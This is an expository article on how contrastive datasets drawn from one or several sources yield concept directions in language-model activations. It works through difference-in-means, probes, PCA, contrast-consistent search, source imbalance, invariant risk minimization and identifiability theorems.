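# Single-source and multi-source datasets for finding concept directions in language models

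## How a contrastive dataset yields a concept direction or subspace

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activations along which texts with some property, such as being true, differ from texts without it. To find one, researchers build a contrastive dataset, which contains one group of examples with the concept and one without it, ideally alike in everything else. They run the model on all the examples and compute how the activations of the two groups differ. Researchers have looked for directions for concepts such as truth, deception, refusal and sentiment, and they use the results to study models and to monitor or change their behaviour.

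A concept direction depends on the examples used to extract it. A source is one way of producing contrastive examples: a dataset, topic, task, prompt format, language, or model that writes the text. A single-source direction comes from the examples of one source, while a multi-source direction comes from several. The simplest way to combine sources is pooling, which means merging all the examples and extracting one direction from them. Researchers can evaluate a direction on new examples from a source used in training (an included-source test) or on examples from a source not used in training (a held-out-source test). A direction can pass the included-source test for every source used in training and still fail a held-out-source test.

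### Activations, and why concepts might be directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes activations by layer, model component and token position. One short sentence therefore yields hundreds of activations, so representing a sentence by a single activation requires choosing which one to use.

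The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it from the discovery in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that popularised the general claim: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The simplest formal version appears in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), where an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

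$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If that were exactly right, subtracting the activations of two texts that share every concept but one would leave only the vector of that concept.

Lee and colleagues list concepts that models encode in shapes other than directions, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral, so the claim that every concept is a direction is false. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions has a lot of support but is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, feature and dataset. A model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but when researchers labelled the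 pieces "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

Superposition is a further complication. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual hypothesis that the features share the space as overlapping, non-orthogonal directions. Moving an activation along one direction then also moves it a little along others.

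### From sentence pairs to a vector

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset from the template "The city of X is in Y." Four pairs in that style are enough to show the procedure.

| With the concept (true) | Without it (false) |
|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | The city of Tokyo is in Poland. |
| The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. | The city of Hanoi is in Canada. |
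| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | The city of Toronto is in Japan. |
| The city of Warsaw is in Poland. | The city of Warsaw is in Vietnam. |

Each city and each country appears exactly once in each column. If activations were sums of concept vectors, subtracting one column's average from the other's would cancel the contributions of Tokyo, Japan and the other cities and countries, leaving the contribution of truth.

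The first step is to run the model on all eight sentences, and the second is to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark made this choice by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt asking it to label a statement TRUE or FALSE, once with a false statement about Chicago and once with Chicago replaced by Toronto, which made the statement true. They then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards TRUE. Copying had a strong effect at the city name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the point where the model was about to answer. They chose the full stop at layer 15. At the last word, the largest variation in activations sometimes reflected only which word it was, with statements ending in "China" forming their own cluster whether true or false.

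What remains is arithmetic. Write $x_i^+$ for the activation of the $i$-th true sentence and $x_i^-$ for that of its false partner, with $n$ pairs in all. Average each group and subtract:

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^-$$

This vector, $w_{\text{DM}}$, is the difference in means. A new sentence's score is the dot product of its activation with $w_{\text{DM}}$, and a higher score means more of the concept. The same vector is also the average of the pair differences $d_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$, so the pairing has no effect on the formula, but it helps make the groups alike when the dataset is built.

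A second method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the group from the activation. In logistic regression the probability that an example has the concept is

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, with $y_i = 1$ for examples that have the concept and $y_i = 0$ for the others:

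$$-\sum_i \Big( y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big) \Big)$$

The concept direction is then $w$. With several thousand dimensions and a few hundred examples, some linear probe will fit almost any labelling perfectly, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept, and even the weakest claim about a probe has to be tested on new examples.

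Both methods return a single vector. The simplest route to a concept subspace, a space that a few directions span together, is principal component analysis (PCA) of the pair differences. The first component is the unit vector along which the differences are largest in total,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

and each later component solves the same problem at right angles to those before it. Keeping the first $k$ of them gives a subspace of dimension $k$, which is "low-rank" when $k$ is small.

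Standard PCA software first subtracts the average from the data. If every difference runs from false to true, that average is the difference in means, so subtracting it removes the direction the researcher wanted. Researchers can instead leave the average in, as the formula above does, or subtract each pair in random order, so that the concept shows up as variation in both directions. A method called linear artificial tomography does the latter. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pairing activations at random, scaling every difference to length one and taking the first component. A large component may also have nothing to do with the concept. In the table above, the first pair differs in country (Japan against Poland) as well as in truth. Averaging cancels the country differences, but PCA squares each difference before adding, so they remain, and the second component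 (or the first, if geography is the stronger signal) may well encode countries.

### Why a probe and a difference in means can disagree

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Truth shifts them along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the fame of the city, shifts them along (0.6, 0.8). Fame contributes a variance of 9 along its direction, and background noise adds a variance of 1 in every direction. Famous cities are equally common in true and false sentences, so fame shifts both means equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference in means therefore points along (1, 0), the truth direction.

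Logistic regression gives a different direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within both groups, its weights point along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$. In the example that is roughly (0.68, −0.43), about 33 degrees away from the truth direction. This tilt helps a classifier because fame overlaps with truth and so adds noise to any score measured along (1, 0). The tilted weights remove most of that noise. When scaled to length one, they change the score by 0.07 for a unit step along the fame direction, instead of 0.6. But the tilted vector is fitted to separate the groups under this dataset's particular mixture of nuisances, and a different mixture would have a different best tilt. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the training distribution, and use the plain difference in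 means elsewhere.

### Measures

**Cosine similarity** compares two directions regardless of their length:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two vectors in the fame example have a cosine of 0.84. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. With 5,000 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.014 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 between directions from two datasets is much larger than expected by chance, but the directions are still far from identical.

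**AUROC** is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower values mean the probe tends to score negatives above positives. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. If a new source raises all the scores by the same amount, accuracy can fall to 50% while AUROC stays at 1, so the same probe may look useless or perfect if a paper reports only one of the two figures.

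**Steering effect** is the change in the output when researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. Marks and Tegmark took the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE, and divided the change in this difference by its normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Wu and colleagues had a language model grade the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the grades by their harmonic mean, which is low if any one grade is low.

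A direction that classifies statements well may not steer the model well. Marks and Tegmark extracted directions from the city sentences and used them to steer LLaMA-2-13B on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In turning false into true, the logistic-regression direction had an effect of 0.13 and the difference in means 0.77, although the two classified those statements about equally well. The tilt described above is a plausible explanation, but logistic regression does not always steer worse. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, and in the opposite experiment, turning true into false, logistic regression had the larger effect, 0.99 to 0.89.

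**Concept erasure** removes the directions in the activations that a linear classifier could use to recover the concept. Iterative nullspace projection, the method in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier, deletes the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vector, and repeats until no new classifier beats chance. One round is seldom enough. In the fame example, deleting the tilted probe direction leaves 54% of the gap between the two means, which the next classifier can use.

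Least-squares concept erasure directly removes the difference between the groups' means. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have equal means, and gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes them equal. For a concept with two values, this edit removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that evens out the variance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found by experiment that removing the difference in means once hides a concept about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

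The theorem covers classifiers judged by their average convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the group means are equal. For example, if one group always scores 0 and the other scores 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, both means are 0 and the AUROC is 0.9. Any erasure formula also relies on the means of one dataset, so it removes whatever separated the groups in that dataset, which may be more or less than the concept.

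### Where contrastive data come from

Many experiments reuse existing benchmarks. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used ten, including film reviews, news topics, story completion and yes–no questions. They attached a right or wrong label to each text and used an average of nine prompt wordings per benchmark. Benchmarks provide variety and ready-made answers, but they weren't designed to make the two contrasted groups match.

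Hand-written or templated pairs, like the city sentences, can be matched much more closely but are narrower. Even these pairs have confounds, which are properties that differ between the groups along with the concept. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text, so a direction from this dataset could encode "likely text" as easily as "true".

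A third option is to have a language model write the examples. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to produce training sets of 144 examples for each of 500 concepts per task. For the positive half, GPT-4o mini answered instructions while working the concept into its answers. For the negative half, they sampled ordinary answers from Gemma 2, the model they intended to steer, across a broader mix of text, code and mathematics. This costs under $0.00006 per example, but GPT-4o mini wrote all of the positive training examples and none of the negative ones, so a method could separate the two halves by which model wrote them instead of by the concept. Their evaluation data can partly expose this shortcut because they include hard negatives, which are texts by GPT-4o mini that use a related word in a different sense.

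Researchers can also vary the instructions and keep the topic the same. Wehner and colleagues give the example of telling a model to be honest in one set of prompts and to lie in the other, then subtracting the activations. Because the instructions must differ between the two sets, the difference in activations may reflect the wording of the instructions as well as any state they produce.

A new source must produce its examples differently, so adding rows from the same template does not create one. The difference can be small, such as another wording of the prompt, or large, such as a switch from capital cities to film reviews or from English to Chinese. A held-out-source test is more demanding when the difference is larger, so saying that a direction "generalises" means little without specifying what changed between the sources.

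### What made Contrast-Consistent Search work

An episode from the search for truth directions shows how much the data decide. Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model takes to be true without telling it any answers. They wrote out each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version of each pair is true, but the method does not know which. They subtracted from every "Yes" activation the average of the "Yes" group, and likewise for "No", so that the answer word itself would drop out. Then they trained a probe $p$, without labels, to minimise

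$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version. The first term asks that the two probabilities add up to one, and the second that one of them be close to zero. The argument for this method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), was that truth obeys such consistency rules and few other features do.

It reached 71.2% accuracy on average, against 67.2% for asking the models directly. But the same paper also tried plain PCA on the pair differences, with no consistency loss at all, and that reached 70.1%. A variant that looks for a direction with two clusters reached 70.2%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with the observation that contrast pairs and standard methods were doing much of the work, and their own experiments largely bear him out.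 A line of algebra makes the result less surprising. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores of the two versions along some direction, each with average zero, PCA looks for the direction that maximises

$$E[(a-b)^2] = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab]$$

which is large when scores are extreme and the two versions get opposite ones. Confidence and consistency are already there in the variance of the differences.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss cannot single out truth, because for any yes–no property of the questions, some probe achieves a perfect loss while predicting that property. They also tested the methods on film-review prompts for the model Chinchilla-70B, appending "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the sentiment of the review fell to chance for all the unsupervised methods. PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the random word, and so did CCS in a substantial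 number of its runs. When the prompts instead included a more natural insertion, the stated opinion of a character called Alice, the methods recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Both versions of a question contained the same inserted word. If activations were simple sums of separate contributions from the word and the answer, subtracting one version's activations from the other's would have cancelled the word's contribution. It did not, so the model must also encode some combination of word and answer. Matching the two sides of a pair therefore protects less well against shared features than it would if activations were additive.

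Labels would have helped with "Banana", because a word inserted at random is equally common among right and wrong answers, so its effect tends to average out. But they don't help with a property that correlates with the label throughout the dataset. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a direction computed from finite contrastive data may pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept in that data.

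Suppose a truth direction extracted from city sentences and another extracted from film reviews have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Each may be the same underlying direction plus confounds from its own dataset, or the samples may have been small. The model may also encode the concept differently in different settings; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift across layers or languages. Or one name may cover two concepts. Lee and colleagues find that "gender" refers to the step from "king" to "queen" in one paper and to bias in sentences about nurses in another. The formulas above can't distinguish these cases or establish which direction represents the concept, because each formula fits a direction to a single dataset.

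## What one dataset can determine and what several can add

Let $c$ be what a concept contributes to the difference between the two groups of a dataset, and $s$ what a confound contributes. The difference in means is their sum, $d = c + s$. The dataset can't determine $c$ and $s$ separately, because any other vector $c'$ fits equally well if $d - c'$ is treated as the confound's contribution. More examples from the same source make the estimate of $d$ more precise but don't help separate $c$ from $s$.

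Adding sources is not enough to separate the concept from the confounds. Suppose source $k$ yields $d_k = c + s_k$, where $c$ is the concept direction and $s_k$ is that source's confound. For any other vector $c'$, replacing $c$ with $c'$ and each $s_k$ with $d_k - c'$ gives the same observations. So every method of combining sources has to assume something about the confounds, for instance that they point in unrelated directions, or that they change from source to source while the concept stays the same.

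Steering tests do not identify a unique direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts with an approximation. To first order, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by $\alpha J v$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. The paper also compares two vectors extracted from the same 50 prompt pairs, the difference in means and a first principal component, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers scored the steered texts almost alike, with every gap below 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither vector steered much, which is a real possibility when two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 have the same effect.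 The algebra is stronger support than the experiment, though it requires $v_0$ to have no effect on any prompt, which is a stricter condition than having none on a single prompt.

### Averaging in a toy model

Give the concept vector $c$ length 1. Let each source add a confound of length 2 at right angles to $c$, so that the two groups differ more in the confound than in the concept. Each $d_k$ then has length $\sqrt5$ and a cosine of $1/\sqrt5 = 0.45$ with the concept. If the confounds of $K$ sources are also at right angles to one another, they partly cancel in the average, and the cosine of the average with the concept is

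$$\cos(\bar d, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/K}}$$

This gives 0.71 for four sources and 0.89 for sixteen. Reaching 0.95 takes 37 sources, and 0.99 nearly 200.

If all the sources share one confound, averaging does not cancel it, and the cosine with the concept stays at 0.45 no matter how many sources there are. Partly overlapping confounds also limit the average. When every two confounds have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the average's cosine with the concept cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{1+4\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.25$ this limit is 0.71, which four sources with unrelated confounds already reach.

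Agreement between sources is a poor guide to which case applies. The cosine between two sources' vectors is $(1+4\rho)/5$, which is 0.2 when the confounds are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, so agreement is highest when averaging helps least. A cosine of 0.3, as in the earlier example of city sentences and film reviews, could come equally well from slightly overlapping confounds ($\rho = 0.125$) or from unrelated confounds combined with a somewhat longer concept vector (length 1.31).

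If we add noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, we can convert these cosines into AUROC values. In the table below, the held-out source has a new confound at right angles to all the others.

| Direction | AUROC, included source | AUROC, held-out source |
|---|---|---|
| From one source | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Average of 4 sources | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Average of 16 sources | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The concept itself | 0.76 | 0.76 |

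As a direction gets closer to the concept, its score on the included sources falls, because it relies less on confounds that help on those sources. A multi-source direction may therefore be the better estimate of the concept even if it scores lower than a single-source direction on the single source's data. The held-out score is also imperfect, because it depends on which source the researcher holds out. The single-source direction still scores 0.94 on a new source with the same confound as the training source, but only 0.17 if the confound is reversed, so that it accompanies the examples without the concept.

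Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, apply the averaging argument to the pairs within one dataset. They suggest that the difference in means steers towards truthfulness because variation orthogonal to the concept averages out over a diverse set of true and false answers. In the toy model, each pair is then a small source with its own confound, and averaging does not remove a confound that all the pairs share.

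They infer that any weighted average of the pair differences should steer in roughly the same way, so they gave more weight to training sentences that resemble the input. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the multiple-choice accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the plain average and 25.7% without steering. If the differences contained only a common direction plus fluctuations that cancel out, weighting by similarity should not help, so the small improvement is weak evidence that the best direction varies with the input.

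#### More sources or just more data

Averaging over more sources usually also means using more examples, which improves the estimate by itself. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions with independent noise of variance 1 in each, and a source supplies 200 examples per group. The sampling error in the difference in means then has a length of about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 4096/200} = 6.4$, much larger than both the concept and the confound, and the cosine with the concept is only 0.15. Using 800 examples per group from the same source raises the cosine to 0.26, and spreading those 800 over four sources raises it to 0.29, so most of the improvement comes from the quantity of data. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions, so the error is usually smaller, but a fair comparison of single-source and multi-source directions still has to hold the total number of examples fixed.

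Unequal lengths can also make the average less accurate. Suppose three sources have confounds of length 2 and a fourth has one of length 10. The average of all four has a cosine of 0.35 with the concept, which is worse than any of the first three sources alone. Scaling every $d_k$ to length 1 before averaging raises the cosine to 0.62, and leaving out the fourth source raises it to 0.65.

### Pooling when the sources are unbalanced

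Pooling equals averaging only if the sources have the same share of positive examples. Write $m_k$ for the midpoint between the two group means of source $k$, which reflects its topic and format. Let $\pi_k^+$ be the fraction of all positive examples that come from source $k$, and $\pi_k^-$ the fraction of all negative ones. The pooled difference in means is

$$w = \sum_k (\pi_k^+ - \pi_k^-)\, m_k \;+\; \frac12 \sum_k (\pi_k^+ + \pi_k^-)\, d_k$$

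The second sum is an average of the sources' own directions. The first has nothing to do with the concept.

For example, two sources A and B might be the same size, with 90% positive examples in A and 10% in B. Source A then supplies nine tenths of the positives and one tenth of the negatives, so the first sum is $0.8\,(m_A - m_B)$. If the midpoints are 5 apart, in a direction unrelated to the other terms, this term has length 4, while the concept has length 1. The cosine with the concept is then 0.23, compared with 0.58 for two balanced sources. With a milder imbalance of 55% to 45%, the cosine is still 0.55.

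A probe trained on the same pool can also learn to recognise the source instead of the concept. A probe that labels everything from A positive and everything from B negative gets 90% accuracy on the pooled test set but can't distinguish the groups within either source. Scoring the probe separately on each source reveals this. For a difference in means, taking the difference within each source before averaging prevents the problem, as does giving every source the same share of positives.

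Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's medical images to the training data can make a disease classifier worse, even when this makes the training data more similar to the test data. Each hospital's images contain their own artefacts, so when disease rates differ between hospitals, the artefacts correlate with disease. Balancing the data to remove this correlation improved performance in some cases, but not reliably.

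A skewed mix of topics has a similar effect inside one dataset. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten of the concepts that Wu and colleagues had used for steering and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural proportions and one with about 90% of the examples from a single group. With the skewed data, the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the average of all the concepts' means had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

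Their remedy uses the other concepts in the dataset to find out which directions are irrelevant. For each concept they compute a scatter matrix $S$, which measures how far its examples spread from the common centre in every direction. For the target concept $t$ they then form

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_t} S_j$$

where $\mathcal N_t$ contains the other concepts and $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. They project the target's mean difference onto the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, along which the target spreads more than the others do. In the skewed dataset the projection cut the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and brought the score to 0.543, close to the 0.583 obtained by deleting the known topic direction outright. The method needs no topic labels, but it can only discount a nuisance that shows up among the other concepts. A confound peculiar to the target's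 own examples adds to $S_t$ alone, and the method would treat it as part of the concept.

### Separate directions that pass as one

Suppose source A separates its two groups only along $e_1$, and source B only along an orthogonal direction, $e_2$. The sum $e_1 + e_2$ classifies both, because in each source one term separates the groups and the other adds only a little noise. A researcher who pooled A and B and tested on new examples from each would find one direction that works on both, although the sources have no direction in common.

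Spaces with thousands of dimensions allow many such combinations. Suppose ten sources separate their groups along ten orthogonal directions, one per source, each with a gap of 1 between the means and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the ten directions has an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of these sources, but 0.5 on an eleventh source whose groups differ only along another orthogonal direction.

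Testing a direction on the sources used to extract it, however many there are, therefore can't show that a model represents a concept in one common way. Extracting a direction from A and testing it on B is more informative, because in this example it gives 0.5. But a direction may also transfer because A and B share a confound.

### Stacking and shared subspaces

Researchers can also analyze the space that the difference vectors span instead of averaging them. In the toy model, the four vectors form the rows of a matrix $D$. Each row has a squared length of 5 and each pair of rows has a dot product of 1, so the squared singular values are 8, 4, 4 and 4. The first singular vector is the average direction again, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$. The other three have no component along $c$, because they are combinations of differences between the four vectors, in which $c$ cancels.

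Keeping all four dimensions therefore adds only confounds. The cosine between the concept and its nearest vector in the four-dimensional span is 0.71, the same as its cosine with the average alone, while the corresponding cosine for each of the four confounds is 0.94. A probe that can use the whole span can fit the included sources very well by using their confounds. A single dominant singular value also does not show that the concept has been isolated, since four sources with one shared confound give squared singular values of 20, 0, 0 and 0.

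Things improve if each source yields a subspace that contains the concept and the confound as separate directions. This can happen when the strength of the confound varies among the pairs of a source, so that PCA of the pair differences recovers two dimensions instead of one. Let the first source give the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the second the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_3$. The matrix that projects onto a plane has eigenvalue 1 for directions inside it and 0 for directions at right angles to it. The sum of the two projections is

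$$P_1 + P_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&&\\&1&\\&&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&&\\&0&\\&&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&&\\&1&\\&&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The shared direction $e_1$ stands out with eigenvalue 2. If four planes each contained the concept and a different confound, the concept would have eigenvalue 4 and each confound would have eigenvalue 1. This would recover the concept direction exactly, whereas averaging reached only 0.71.

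The contrast is less clear when the subspaces are estimated. If the closest directions of two subspaces form an angle $\theta$, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + \cos\theta$ instead of 2. The comparison is also informative only if the subspaces are small, because any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 5,000-dimensional space share at least 1,000 dimensions, whatever they encode.

Generalized canonical correlation analysis applies the same idea to matched examples. In the form used by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, it looks for common coordinates $G$ that a linear map can reproduce from every activation matrix $X_k$:

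$$\min_{G,\,\{W_k\}} \sum_k \| G - X_k W_k \|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } G^\top G = I$$

For a fixed $G$, the best $W_k$ projects $G$ onto the space spanned by the columns of $X_k$. The best $G$ consists of the leading eigenvectors of the sum of these projections, as in the small example. But the projections now act on vectors with one entry per example instead of directions in activation space, so row $i$ must describe the same item in every matrix. Xu and colleagues compared layers of one model on the same prompts, so their rows match. Translations of the same sentences would also meet this requirement, but a set of sentences about cities and a set of film reviews would not.

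Both versions find whatever the sources share. A confound present in every source gets the same top eigenvalue as the concept.

### Predictors that are optimal in every source

Averaging treats variation between sources as noise to cancel. Some research on generalisation in machine learning instead uses this variation to identify confounds, and calls the sources "environments".

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates the approach with pictures of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures may rely on the green background to identify cows. Comparing the two countries shows that this association isn't stable, but shuffling the pictures into one dataset removes the information needed for the comparison.

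Their numerical example has two possible predictors of a quantity $Y$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, which equals $X_1$ plus noise. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance 10 in one source and 20 in the other. Regression on both predictors gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first source, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Regression on the pooled data would rely mostly on $X_2$, because it predicts $Y$ more accurately in both sources, and would fail in a source where $X_2$ no longer follows $Y$.

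Invariant risk minimization therefore searches for features $\Phi$ on which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every source. With $R_k$ for the error in source $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_k R_k(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_k(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } k$$

This is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that grows when rescaling the predictor's output would lower the error in some source. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a case in which two sources are enough to determine the invariant predictor, but a practical form of the method misses it because its criterion differs from the definition of invariance.

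Even exact invariant risk minimization fails on the toy model. In every source, the groups differ by 2 along the sum of all $K$ confound directions, because of the first confound in source 1, the second in source 2, and so on. This sum therefore looks like a stable feature. With equal noise everywhere, the best predictor that combines it with the concept points along $c + \frac{2}{K}\sum_k u_k$, where $u_k$ is the unit vector of confound $k$. This is the average $\bar d$. The predictor satisfies the invariance constraint, and the method would select it over the concept alone because its error is lower on every training source.

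Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2020) prove the general result for a linear model very close to this one. With unlimited data, the method finds the predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if there are more sources than dimensions in which confounds can vary. They expect complex data to have far more confound dimensions than sources. For nonlinear features, they construct a predictor that passes the penalised test almost perfectly and matches the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like one trained on the pooled data when the test source differs enough from the training sources.

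The approach works best when sources share a confound in different amounts. Let $d_1 = c + 2u$ and $d_2 = c + u$. Their average has a cosine of only 0.55 with the concept, and adding a hundred more sources in the same mix wouldn't raise it. But the difference $d_1 - d_2 = u$ is the confound itself, and removing that direction from either vector leaves exactly $c$.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm stacks the mean of the positive examples from each source, subtracts the average row and runs PCA. It then discards the directions along which the means vary and trains a classifier on the rest. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, it provably succeeds with one more source than there are confound dimensions. A second version compares covariances and needs only two sources, if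 the confounds' variance differs between them.

The first algorithm, applied to the difference vectors of the four toy sources, would remove the three differences between confounds but keep their sum, which again gives 0.71. Adding a fifth source with the first confound reversed would let the algorithm remove the sum too, leaving only the concept. In a language model, the positive means also reflect each source's topic and format. These add dimensions of variation, so even more sources are needed.

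None of this helps against a confound that is equally strong in every source. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) note in *Invariant Language Modeling* that the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious. They continued training two small language models on two environments, clean Wikipedia articles and raw web pages of Wikipedia articles. The models predicted clean text better after invariant training than after ordinary training, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.43 against 4.71 for one model and 3.66 against 3.93 for the other. The environments differed in page formatting, so the models learned to ignore it.

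### When the data provably determine a concept

A concept is identifiable if the data determine it up to differences that don't matter, such as its scale. Rajendran and colleagues prove a result of this kind for data that some unknown function, possibly very nonlinear, generates from hidden variables $z$. A simple concept is a vector $a$, and the dot product $a \cdot z$ measures how strongly an example has it. The researcher begins with a base dataset and obtains the others by filtering the same base distribution $p(z)$ for a concept at some level $b$, with Gaussian error:

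$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b - a\cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

By the theorem, $n$ concepts are identifiable from about $n + 2$ datasets, however many hidden variables there are. For five concepts among 1,000 hidden variables, seven datasets suffice. Earlier theory, which aimed to recover every hidden variable, required about 1,000 datasets. The theorem requires a differentiable generating function that gives different observations for different values of the hidden variables, and the concepts must be linearly independent. The datasets must combine the concepts at sufficiently varied levels, and for every two concepts, some dataset must select for the first without the second.

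These "datasets" are not sources in the sense used so far. For a single concept the theorem asks for three: the base data, a set filtered for a high level and a set filtered for a low level. The last two are the halves of one contrastive dataset. Dividing their densities shows why no further variety is necessary:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}(z)}{p_{\text{low}}(z)} = \frac{b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{low}}}{\sigma^2}\; a\cdot z + \text{constant}$$

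The base distribution cancels, so logistic regression on $z$ with unlimited data would recover $a$, even if the concept is correlated with other properties in the base data. The formula gives the direction for reading the concept, which may differ from the direction for adding it, as in the earlier example of truth and fame.

The guarantee depends on the filtering. It excludes any property that enters one half in another way, such as through a different author, template or instruction. These confounds are the reason for using several sources.

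*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops the assumption that concepts are linear and compares classes instead. In its example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to sharks from those turtles have, but separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires a class that has only one of them. If the classes are varied enough, all class-dependent concepts are identifiable. Otherwise, the guarantee still covers the concepts for which suitable comparisons exist. The proof assumes that concepts are independent of one another within each class and relies on a preference for the model with the fewest links between classes and concepts.

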